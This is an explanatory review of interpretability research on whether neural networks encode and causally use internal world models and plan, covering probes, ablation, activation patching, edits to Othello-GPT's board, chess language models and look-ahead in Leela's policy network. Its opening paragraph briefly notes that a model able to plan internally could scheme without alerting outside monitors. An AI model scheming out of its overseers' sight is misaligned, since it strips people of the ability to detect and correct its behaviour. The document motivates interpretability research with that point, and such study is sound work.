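# Whether a neural network plans with its internal world model: evidence from interventions

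## What it means to encode a world, to use it and to plan with it

A neural network's world model is its internal representation of the situation it has to deal with, such as which disc lies on which square of a board, where the walls of a maze stand, or what value a variable holds halfway through a program. Researchers have found world models in networks that nobody designed to contain them, including some trained only to predict the next move in a game. A bolder claim is that such a network also plans, meaning that it uses its model to work out what would follow from each possible action and then acts on the answer. A network that plans may reach a goal by a route that never came up in training, which makes it harder to predict. It may also be harder to oversee. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a language model able to plan without writing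 the plan down could scheme without alerting outside monitors.

A world model may represent only the world state, the facts about the environment at one moment. It may also include a transition model, which is information about how actions change those facts. A photograph of a chessboard, for example, records a world state but not how a bishop moves. A network may likewise represent the state without a transition model, in which case it cannot plan with its world model.

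### Reading a fact out of a network

A network turns input into output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. To test whether the activations contain some fact, such as whether a door in a maze is open, researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer and label each record with the true answer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and predicts "open" if the sum passes a threshold. If the probe predicts correctly on new inputs, the fact is encoded in the activations.

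A high score may owe more to the probe than to the network. If the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe could get these tags right only by memorising which word went with which tag. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the other, whose accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.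 Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. Tagging was slightly more accurate from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but linear probes on the second layer were more selective (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of the word is easier to pick out in the first.

Random tags suit facts about single words, but Belinkov's review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), found it less clear how to apply the idea more broadly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one adaptation. Its probes predict whether activations from a given point in a language model's reasoning will work when transplanted into another run. Early points succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all activations from the same position the same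 random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Board and maze studies need a comparable baseline, such as a probe trained on the raw input or on a network with random weights. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes extracted a good deal of information even from random networks.

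Such controls address the probe but leave open whether the network uses the fact. Belinkov attributes this difficulty to the order of work. Researchers train the probe on activations extracted from an already trained network, so the experiment no longer involves the network's own task. In a study by Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy, the training data held a linguistic property constant, so the property could not help the network with its task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the situation to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might reconstruct the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

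*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of a network that encodes a label without using it to choose an answer. Let Z be a label that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the network's last internal state be Z itself. The network scores its two possible answers as 0 and Z − 2, and gives the answer with the higher score. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the network chooses the first answer whatever the value of Z. A probe could still read Z perfectly from the internal state, and could read it from the scores as well.

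### Changing the activations

To learn whether a network uses a fact, researchers have to change its activations during a run and observe the output. They call such a change an intervention, or an edit.

Ablation takes something out. The crude version sets a group of activations to zero. A finer one removes only what a probe reads: if h is the list of activations and w the list of the probe's weights, the edited activations are

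h′ = h − [(h · w) / (w · w)] w

This removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe gives the same answer on every input. In a method they named amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues repeated this step with new probes to remove more of the information, then measured how well the language model still performed its task. Belinkov reports that high probe accuracy did not necessarily mean a large drop in performance after removal. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that a small drop does not show that the network never used the information, because the network may hold a second copy or reach the same behaviour by another path. A large drop is also inconclusive, since the removal may damage neighbouring information.

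In activation patching, researchers replace some activations in one run of a network with those from another. Millière and Buckner give the standard example. Researchers store a language model's activations as it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". They then run the model on the same sentence about Germany, which yields "Berlin", and run that sentence again with one component's activations replaced by the stored ones from the France run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer. One advantage over ablation is that the network actually computes the transplanted activations, though combining them with the rest of the Germany run may still create a state that never arises naturally.

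The most common edit in work on world models adds a probe's weights to the activations: h′ = h + αw, where α sets the strength. If w separates "open" from "shut", adding it pushes the network's internal state towards "open" without changing the input. Giulianelli and colleagues made an early edit of this kind in 2018, when they used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its subject-verb agreement. The risk comes from the strength of the edit. Barez and colleagues note that such an edit may alter several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour through an unintended pathway. A sensible comparison is to add a random vector of similar size, which should have much less effect.

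A network causally uses a fact when editing its representation of that fact changes the output as a change in the fact itself should. If an agent stumbles into a wall after an edit, the edited activations affect its behaviour but may not represent the door. If an edit from "open" to "shut" makes the agent take another passage, the activations matter as a representation of the door. Millière and Buckner list three criteria for representation from mainstream philosophical theories: the activations carry information about a feature, they influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and they can misrepresent the feature. Probing provides evidence only for the first. A successful edit provides evidence for the other two together, because it makes the network act on a falsehood planted by the researcher.

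### When a network has a world model

The most careful attempt to say all this in general terms comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their running illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room. A camera turns the room into an image in X, and the network turns the image into a motor command in Y, passing on the way through activations in Z. The candidate model M is a floor plan with the robot's position on it. Five maps connect these spaces:

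- α, from W to X, is the camera.
- f₁, from X to Z, is the first part of the network.
- f₂, from Z to Y, is the rest of the network.
- g, from Z to M, is the probe.
- φ₁, from W to M, is the act of drawing the floor plan directly from the room.

The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the room,

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w)

In words, photographing the room, running the network partway on the photograph and applying the probe gives the same floor plan as drawing it directly from the room. Both g and φ₁ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear maps for g. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because anyone could choose an arbitrary g and call its output the model.

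Further conditions rule out uninteresting cases. A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple map leads straight from the input X to M. A representation can easily fail this condition. For example, word analogies such as that between countries and their capitals appear as directions in the activations of language models, but simple statistics of which words occur near each other already contain rough versions of those directions. A world model is *emergent* if no comparably simple map leads from the output Y back to M. A network trained to classify the sentiment of reviews has to represent sentiment somewhere, so finding that representation is not surprising.

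The remaining condition concerns use. Let A be some aspect of the output, such as the robot's direction of travel, and let h be the map that extracts it from Y. The model is *causal* if there is a map φ₂ from M to A such that

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

so that the floor plan alone settles which way the robot goes. If the floor plan settles the entire output, Li and colleagues call the model causally complete, which they think possible for artificial tasks and unlikely for a large chatbot.

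They also imagine a network that fails here. Its activations split into two parts, Z = Z₁ ⊕ Z₂, with the world model in Z₁, but f₂ reads only Z₂. For example, the first fifty activations of the vacuum cleaner's network might hold a perfect floor plan, while the last fifty hold a few crude signals about nearby obstacles, which alone drive the motors. A probe would find the floor plan, and the plan may well be learned and emergent. Yet if a researcher moved every wall in the plan, the robot would follow the same path. On ordinary images the causal equation might still appear to hold, because the floor plan and the obstacle signals reflect the same room and so vary together. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on activations outside the range that real inputs produce. Editing activations is one way to create such cases.

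In practice, none of these equations holds exactly. Li and colleagues treat an approximate fit as evidence that the model explains part of the behaviour and rules of thumb explain the rest. They cite a network trained on the board game Othello as an example of this mixture.

Their definition requires a representation of the current state but not of what happens next, and they explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. A vacuum cleaner that turned whenever its internal floor plan showed a wall ahead could satisfy every condition without predicting anything. *A Calibrated Test of Internal Action Maps* (2026) tests separately for a representation of those effects. Once a state can be read from the network, one set of tests checks whether the output depends on it. An independent set checks whether some internal operation turns the representation of one state into that of the next,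 as the action does in the world. Success in the first set is no evidence of success in the second. One of the paper's test worlds has 121 positions and ten possible actions. The networks learn to predict the end point of sequences of up to six actions and are then tested on sequences of seven to twelve, where memorised sequences should be of little help.

### When a network plans

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under its definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. A network that represents a route but would take it wherever it led has not evaluated it, so it is not planning. Neither is a network whose evaluation never affects its output.

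Earlier definitions of planning in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually required an explicit world model. MuZero, for instance, has a learned model of its environment and a search procedure designed to run on it. Bush and colleagues were studying an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban without an explicit model, so their definition requires only that the network make predictions, by whatever method. This definition is close to the one in classical AI, where planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and to one from neuroscience, where planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

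An older approach tests for planning by looking at behaviour. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) found that such an agent generalised to new puzzles, learned from little data and solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Bush and colleagues accept that this looks like planning, but point out that complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so they look for the three conditions inside the network.

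Hanna and Ameisen propose a different test for language models, which usually write one word at a time. The model must have an internal representation of a later word, and that representation must cause it to write both that word and an earlier context that fits. Decoding a future word from the model's activations is not enough, since a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable later words without needing a plan. It is also not enough for a model to represent "Austin" while it writes "The capital of Texas is", because "is" would come next with or without that representation. The test is causal and captures writing towards a target, but it doesn't require the model to predict the outcomes of different targets. A model could therefore pass it and still fail the second condition of Bush and colleagues.

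Weaker abilities can be mistaken for planning. Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. Search means generating and comparing several possible futures. A network could look ahead along one promising line of moves without ever comparing it with another. From here on, planning means choosing an action by forming plans, evaluating their predicted consequences and acting on the result.

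### Three networks at a junction

A hypothetical agent is at a fork in a passage. The left branch leads through a door to a reward worth 10, the right branch to one worth 6. The left door is open. Three different networks can control the agent. A probe reads "left door open" from all three with perfect accuracy, and all three send the agent left.

The first network always outputs "left", which it might learn to do if the left door was open almost throughout training. The second has a reflex to output "left" if the door is open and "right" otherwise. The third calculates what each branch would yield, then outputs the direction with the larger number. It gets 10 for left and 6 for right when the door is open, and 0 for left and 6 for right when it is shut.

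The researchers edit the encoded fact from "open" to "shut" without changing the real door. The habitual network still goes left, so it encodes the fact without using it. The other two networks turn right. Repeating the experiment will not distinguish these two, because the door can only be open or shut, and the reflex and the calculation produce the same turn in each case.

Editing a second fact can distinguish the two networks. Suppose the left branch may be blocked two steps beyond the junction. Training included blockages in other passages, so the networks could learn what a blockage does, but never one behind an open left door. The researchers leave the door at "open" and edit the representation of the distant square to "blocked". The network that calculates outcomes now gets 0 for left and 6 for right, so it turns right. The reflex network depends only on the door, so it turns left.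 Training must exclude this combination because the reflex network could otherwise have learned an extra rule to cover it. A failure to turn right would be harder to interpret than a success, because the edit might have missed the place where the network stores the blockage.

| Network | No edit | Door edited to "shut" | Door "open", blockage edited in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | left | left | left |
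| Reflex on the door | left | right | left |
| Calculates outcomes | left | right | right |
| Counts obstacles | left | right | right |

The last row shows why even this result falls short of proof. A fourth network starts from 10 for the left branch, subtracts 8 for a shut door and 8 for a blockage, and goes left if the total is above 6. When the door is open but there is a blockage behind it, a combination the network never encountered, the total is 2 and the agent turns right. Yet nothing in the network corresponds to going left, walking on and running into the obstacle. The researchers could then edit in a side passage that leads around the blockage. This makes the left reward reachable again, so a network that calculates outcomes should go left, while the fourth network still gets 2 and goes right. But a network with an extra rule about side passages would also pass this test.

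A rulebook with one entry for each possible situation would reproduce every choice a planner makes. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ situations, so ten facts need 1,024 entries and thirty need more than a billion. Li and colleagues make a similar point about noughts and crosses, where a program could predict every board perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves, and few people would say that it had a model of the game. Behaviour under edits therefore cannot rule out a rulebook, but it can make one less plausible, because the network would have to store the rules in limited space and get the right ones for combinations it never saw. This means that evidence for planning comes in degrees. It would be stronger evidence than another correct turn if researchers found the sequence "left, forward, forward" in the activations before the agent moves, saw its predicted result worsen when they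 edited in the blockage, and showed that this change makes the agent go right.

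## Othello: editing the board inside a move predictor

Othello is a board game for two players, Black and White, on 64 squares. Play starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. Players take turns placing a disc on an empty square, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

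In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, built like a language model, on lists of Othello moves. The network, Othello-GPT, predicted the next move from the moves so far, each given as the name of a square. It never received a board, the rules or the colours of the discs. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so they contained no strategy to learn. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this accuracy, because a copy trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02 per cent of the time.

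A network could predict legal moves by keeping track of the board. To test whether their network did, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang's warning about such probes applies here too. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board.

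### Flipping one disc

Suppose that Black is to move, C4 is empty, D4 holds a white disc, and E4 holds a black one. Black may play C4 because it would trap the disc on D4. Suppose also that D5 is white, that D3 and D6 are empty, and that no other line makes C4 or D6 legal. Black may not play D6, because there is no black disc beyond the white discs on D5 and D4. If D4 were black, C4 would be illegal because it would trap nothing, and D6 would be legal because it would trap the disc on D5. A network that uses its internal board to predict moves should therefore stop predicting C4 and start predicting D6 when researchers change D4 from white to black on that board.

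Li, Hopkins and colleagues made such flips without touching the list of moves. They ran the network up to a chosen layer and took the activations x at the latest move, from which the probe read a board B. They wrote down a target board B′ that differed from B in one disc, and measured the probe's error L against B′. Then they shifted the activations in the direction that reduced this error,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

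where α is the size of the step, and repeated the step until the probe read B′. The weights of the network and of the probe stayed fixed throughout.

One such edit is not enough, because the next layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the true board, and it may turn the disc back. In one example, the researchers flipped C4 at the fifth layer and the sixth undid the change. They therefore repeated the edit after each layer until the last. Starting at the fourth layer worked best, since the early layers do not yet represent the board reliably and a late start leaves too little computation for the change to take effect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg admit that the need for repeated edits does not fit well with their definition of a world model, which is based on the activations in one place. They compare the network to someone who writes and reads on the same scratch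 paper, and note that editing a single layer already had some effect.

To score an edit, the researchers counted the legal moves on B′ and took that many of the network's top predictions. They added the number of illegal moves among these predictions to the number of legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counted as two errors. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the legal moves on B′. After the edit, the average was 0.12, or about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

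A further 1,000 test cases used target boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards cannot have appeared in training, so the network cannot have memorized the right moves for them. Edits that push activations outside their normal range can cause other problems, but those would be more likely to produce wrong moves than right ones. The result also largely answers the doubt about the probe. If the board existed only in the probe's calculations, we would not expect an edit that changed the probe's reading to make the network predict the new board's legal moves.

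### Mine and yours

Probes with a hidden layer turned out to be unnecessary. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT labels discs by whether they belong to the player about to move, not by colour. "Mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a probe for "black" has to combine the label with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum of activations cannot do. Linear probes trained to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, against about 75 per cent for linear probes trained on the colours.

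Because the code is linear, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding vectors. To hand a disc to the other player, they added the "mine" or "yours" vector for that square at every layer. This reduced errors from 2.723 to 0.10, slightly lower than the older method achieved with repeated steps. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" vector, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. Discs in Othello change colour but never leave the board, so erasing them required the network to predict moves after a change that cannot happen in a real game.

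Late in the game, the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which all 64 squares could be read correctly with the first layer at which the top predictions were all legal. If the network works out the moves from the board, the board should come first. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves often came first instead, and increasingly so towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a crude rule about empty squares and their neighbours may be enough. Yet edits to the board after move 30 still cut errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network still seems to use the board as well.

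### Deleting a chess piece

Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same techniques on a version of the network trained on human games, which left open whether networks form usable boards only when trained on huge sets of random games. To address this question, Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) trained two networks, of 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in the written records of 16 million human chess games. The larger network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting. Linear probes on this network identified the contents of each square (empty or one of twelve kinds of piece) with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for a network with random weights.

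For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. He then sampled five moves. The table gives the percentage of moves that were legal for the 16-layer network.

| | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece gone |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| Piece deleted from the activations | 85.4 | 92.0 |

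The rise from 40.5 to 92.0 is weaker evidence than it looks. Without the edit, most of the illegal moves are attempts to move the missing piece, so an edit that merely discouraged the network from moving that piece would also raise the score. The drop from 99.9 to 85.4 is better evidence, because after the edit the network sometimes moved other pieces onto the square where the deleted piece still stood on the real board. Discouraging the network from moving one piece would not lead it to move others onto that piece's square. Since 92.0 exceeds 85.4 by 6.6, at least 6.6 per cent of the sampled moves must have been legal only with the piece gone.

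The edits were also less precise than in Othello. Deleting a pawn from C2 blurred the network's representation of the other pawns, and 8 per cent of moves remained illegal on the edited board. The strength of the edit caused some of these problems. When Karvonen tried a range of strengths for each move, he found one that produced legal moves about 98 per cent of the time. That figure is an upper bound because he chose the strength after seeing the result.

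### A board made of local rules

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board one move at a time, as a person would, over a game of up to 60 moves. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons concluded that it most likely works out the board state using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent local rules.

One neuron, for instance, activates when a player has just moved to A4 and discs already occupy B4 and C4, and it pushes the network's board towards "yours" on B4, C4 and D4. This rule is right often enough to be useful, and later layers usually correct the board when it is wrong. It does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The network seems to get from the board to legal moves in a similar way. A move is legal if it completes one of 1,036 patterns, each a line of opposing discs with a friendly disc at the end. For 75.2 per cent of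 these patterns, the researchers found neurons in three of the later layers that detect them almost perfectly. Ablating such neurons in the middle and later layers, except the last, lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 per cent on average and barely changed the probabilities of other moves.

The edits remain evidence that the network uses a world model, because they show that its moves depend on the board code, whatever rules produce or use that code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as first updating the board and then predicting moves from it. Even a network that relied on a list of patterns could apply the legality rule exactly, if it detected all 1,036 and checked that the target square was empty. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally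 that crude heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms coexist in language models, so finding one does not rule out the other.

The objection is more convincing against the stronger claim that the network has learned how Othello works in general. Rules tied to particular squares may fail on rare boards and may help little with tasks other than the one the network was trained on.

### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

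Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They reasoned that a network that has learned the board should use it when learning a new task from a few examples. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained an Othello network further on 100 labelled move sequences, and recorded its answers on other sequences. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. If the network uses the board, it should give the same answer to two sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers to sequences that lead to different boards. They scored each tendency separately, with 1 meaning perfect and 0 meaning no better than an uninformative network. Both scores are needed because a network that gave every sequence the same answer would score perfectly on the first.

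After training on Othello, a transformer, the same type of network as Othello-GPT, scored 0.703 for treating the same board alike and 0.624 for telling boards apart. Without that training it scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training did not improve the first score and lowered the second. Four other types of network became better at treating the same board alike after training but worse at telling boards apart.

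Vafa and colleagues traced part of the loss to boards that differ but allow the same moves, which the networks were especially likely to confuse. They found the same pattern in networks trained to output the board directly. The predicted boards often contained errors but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks had recovered "enough of" the board to find legal moves, and cite the neuron-level analysis in support.

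These results limit the claim about Othello networks but don't contradict the results of the edits. An edit tests how a trained network uses its activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues changed the weights and tested what the network learned next. A network may use a board for the task it was trained on and fail to use it for another. The score for telling boards apart is also hard to interpret, because a network that represented every square might still give similar answers for boards that differ by a single disc. Boards with the same legal moves are probably similar in other ways, which could explain some of the confusion between them. Still, if Othello-GPT represented the board in a form that any new task could use, training on the game should have helped more than it did.

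### Seven models and what their agreement shows

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reached a more favourable verdict in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the much larger Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, fewer than 0.1 per cent of each model's top predictions were illegal moves, so the ability to predict legal moves is not specific to Othello-GPT's design.

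To test whether the models had also learned the same board, Yuan and Søgaard learned a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's on the same games. They measured how closely the mapped activations pointed in the same direction as the second model's, with 100 per cent meaning perfect agreement. On random games, the scores ranged from 74.2 to 93.1 per cent when the map was learned from matched pairs of activations. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes and edits.

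It is hard to agree, at least about whether the models use an internal board, because the comparison neither decoded a board from any model nor edited one. The final layer produces a model's predictions, so two models may agree there because they predict similar moves. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and 24 to 38 per cent of their top predictions on random games were illegal, so whatever they shared was not yet a reliable way of finding legal moves.

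Fitting a map between two sets of vectors also produces some agreement by itself. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on two variants of Othello at once and compared the probes for the two games. Even shuffled probe vectors reached a similarity of about 0.68 after the best rotation. That figure does not transfer directly to Yuan and Søgaard's models, but it shows why a score of 74 per cent should be compared with a random baseline.

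Decoding the same board from all seven models would be evidence only that they encode it, since all seven could carry information they don't use. To test use, Chawla and colleagues edited the encoded board by adding probe vectors. In one variant of the game, trapped discs leave the board instead of changing colour, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. The probe vectors for this variant and for ordinary Othello had a similarity of only about 0.67 before rotation. Yet adding the vectors from ordinary Othello changed the network's moves in the variant almost as accurately as adding the variant's own, so the two games shared more of a usable board than the similarity suggested.

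### Why legal moves say nothing about planning

Chawla and colleagues describe each of their games by a starting board and two rules. One rule, V, gives the legal moves V(B) on any board B. The other, U, gives the board U(m, B) that results when a player makes move m. The flipping experiments change the network's internal board from B to B′ and check whether its predictions change from V(B) to V(B′). They do, which is strong evidence that the network causally uses its representation of the board. But V depends only on the current board, so a network can compute it perfectly without representing what would happen after any of the legal moves.

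The rule U matters to Othello-GPT because the network has to work out from the list of moves which discs have changed colour. Nanda and colleagues found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting this code for one of those discs reduced errors from 1.686 to 0.486, measured against the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. So the network represents and uses some effects of a move already in its input. To plan, it would also have to work out U(m, B) for moves not yet made, compare the resulting boards and use the comparison in choosing a move.

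Training on random games does not reward a network for considering where each move leads. Every legal move is equally likely to come next, so the best prediction spreads the probability evenly over all of them. Yuan and Søgaard asked their models for two moves in a row, which they present as a test of longer-term planning. After full training on random games, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. But a player can make two legal moves in succession without choosing either for where it leads.

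In games played to win, a good move depends on what follows. Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a copy of Othello-GPT on championship games, then edited one square at a time to see which squares affected its top prediction. In the copy trained on random play, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal, but in the championship copy many other discs mattered as well. This could reflect look-ahead or rules of thumb about good positions, and the edits cannot distinguish between them. The same question remains open for Karvonen's chess networks, which play with some skill, because his deletions tested only whether their moves were legal. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) reasonably concludes that the Othello edits reveal a learned representation of the board with a demonstrated role in prediction. Evidence of planning has to come from edits to something the present board does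 not contain, such as the future moves that researchers have looked for inside the chess program Leela.

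## Chess: future moves inside Leela's policy network

Othello-GPT has to work out the board from a list of moves. Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network, receives the board as input, so finding future moves in its activations would be more surprising than finding the current positions of the pieces.

In the full Leela engine, the network suggests moves and judges positions, and a separate program uses this output to search a tree of hundreds or thousands of possible positions before choosing a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network alone, without this search. The network takes in one board, passes it once through 15 layers and gives a probability to every legal move. It never receives the board that a move would lead to. It still plays well. A bot that used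 only a slightly smaller version of the network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

The network's training gives some reason to expect look-ahead. The network learned to predict which moves the engine's search had favoured, so anything that helps it predict the result of a search in a single pass reduces its error. Internal look-ahead could do this, but so could a very large stock of tactical patterns.

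The network's design makes the question easier to study. Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model does for each word, with 768 numbers per square at every layer. Squares exchange information through components called attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head computes a weight for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 ordered pairs of squares, which sets how much information passes from one square to the other. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the squares where it starts and ends, for example d4 and h4. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares involved, so they looked there.

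Each player's turn counts as one move, so the first move is the one the network has to choose, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the first player's follow-up.

### Hard puzzles and altered boards

Even strong players handle many positions without looking ahead, so Jenner and colleagues needed positions where looking ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of at least three moves. To remove easy puzzles, they used a much weaker network from the Leela project, which has 390,000 adjustable weights to Leela's 109 million. They discarded a puzzle if this network gave any of the player's moves in the line a probability above 10 per cent. They also discarded puzzles where Leela gave any of these moves less than 50 per cent, because a network that misses the best line is unlikely to represent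 it. Finally, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, which kept the lines close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

In one of them, White has a rook on d4 and a knight that can reach g6. The only winning move is to put the knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. The rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate.

To find where the network stores the information behind such a choice, the researchers patched in activations from a run on a slightly different board. The result depends heavily on how the two boards differ. For example, an extra enemy pawn beside the landing square would often spoil a move in a way a crude rule could detect, and patching would then show where the network applies that rule.

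The weak network helped to avoid this. For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept those on which Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10 per cent while the weak network rated the move almost as highly as before. They discarded boards that were much better for the player, since the player could often capture something else on them. From the rest, they chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. In the knight puzzle, the chosen board differs on h6, which is on the same file as h4, so a pawn there could shield the king from the rook.

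### From h4 back to g6

The researchers measured the effect of each patch as a change in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

In the knight puzzle, the most important square changes across the layers. In an early layer it is h6, the only square on which the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, where the rook will give mate. In the late layers it is g6, one of the two squares from which the network computes the score of the knight's move.

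The averages show the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the winning move by an average of 1.88. The researchers compared this with patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. That lowered the log odds by an average of 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. This is a demanding comparison because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle.

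The network has to move information from h4, the target of the third move, to g6, the target of the first. One attention head in layer 12, L12H12, had a far larger average effect than any other head. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that passes information from the third move's target to the first's. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, but these are large reductions for one of about 1.5 million such weights in the network. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

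Other heads seem to help work out what a piece could do once it has moved. The researchers found 78 heads that mostly link squares a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. In the knight puzzle, for example, they would block the information that the rook heads carry from h4 to every square except d4, where the rook starts. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble using what the rook attacks from there. They ran this test on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, which leaves further consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

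The last experiment was a probe for the third move itself. It receives the target of the first move, here g6, and gives every square y a score

s(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

where h_y is the list of activations on square y, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The square with the highest score is the predicted target of the third move. The form copies the way an attention head computes its weights, because L12H12 had suggested that the two squares share information. On puzzles that the probe had not trained on, it was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent on a network with random weights.

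### Could a pattern detector mark the same squares?

These experiments could give the same results whether the network calculates the mate or recognises a familiar pattern. Many club players would solve the knight puzzle without calculating, because they know the pattern in which sacrificing a knight draws a pawn away and opens a line for a rook. A network could learn the same pattern as a whole. To detect it, the network would have to check h4, because the rook has to get there, and send the result to g6, where the network scores the knight's move. Patching h4 would disable this detection, and so would cutting the link from h4 to g6. A probe could also find h4, since that square is part of the pattern.

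Screening with the weak network removed only the puzzles that its own patterns could solve. Leela's network is about 280 times larger and has room for many more patterns, so the screening doesn't show whether Leela solves the remaining puzzles by planning or by pattern matching.

The experiments show that the network looks ahead, even if it has learned the combination by heart. White would not win by playing the rook to h4 immediately, because the knight's move is the only winning one. The square h4 becomes important only after the exchange on g6, so activations that only mapped the threats on the present board would not be enough to explain the result.

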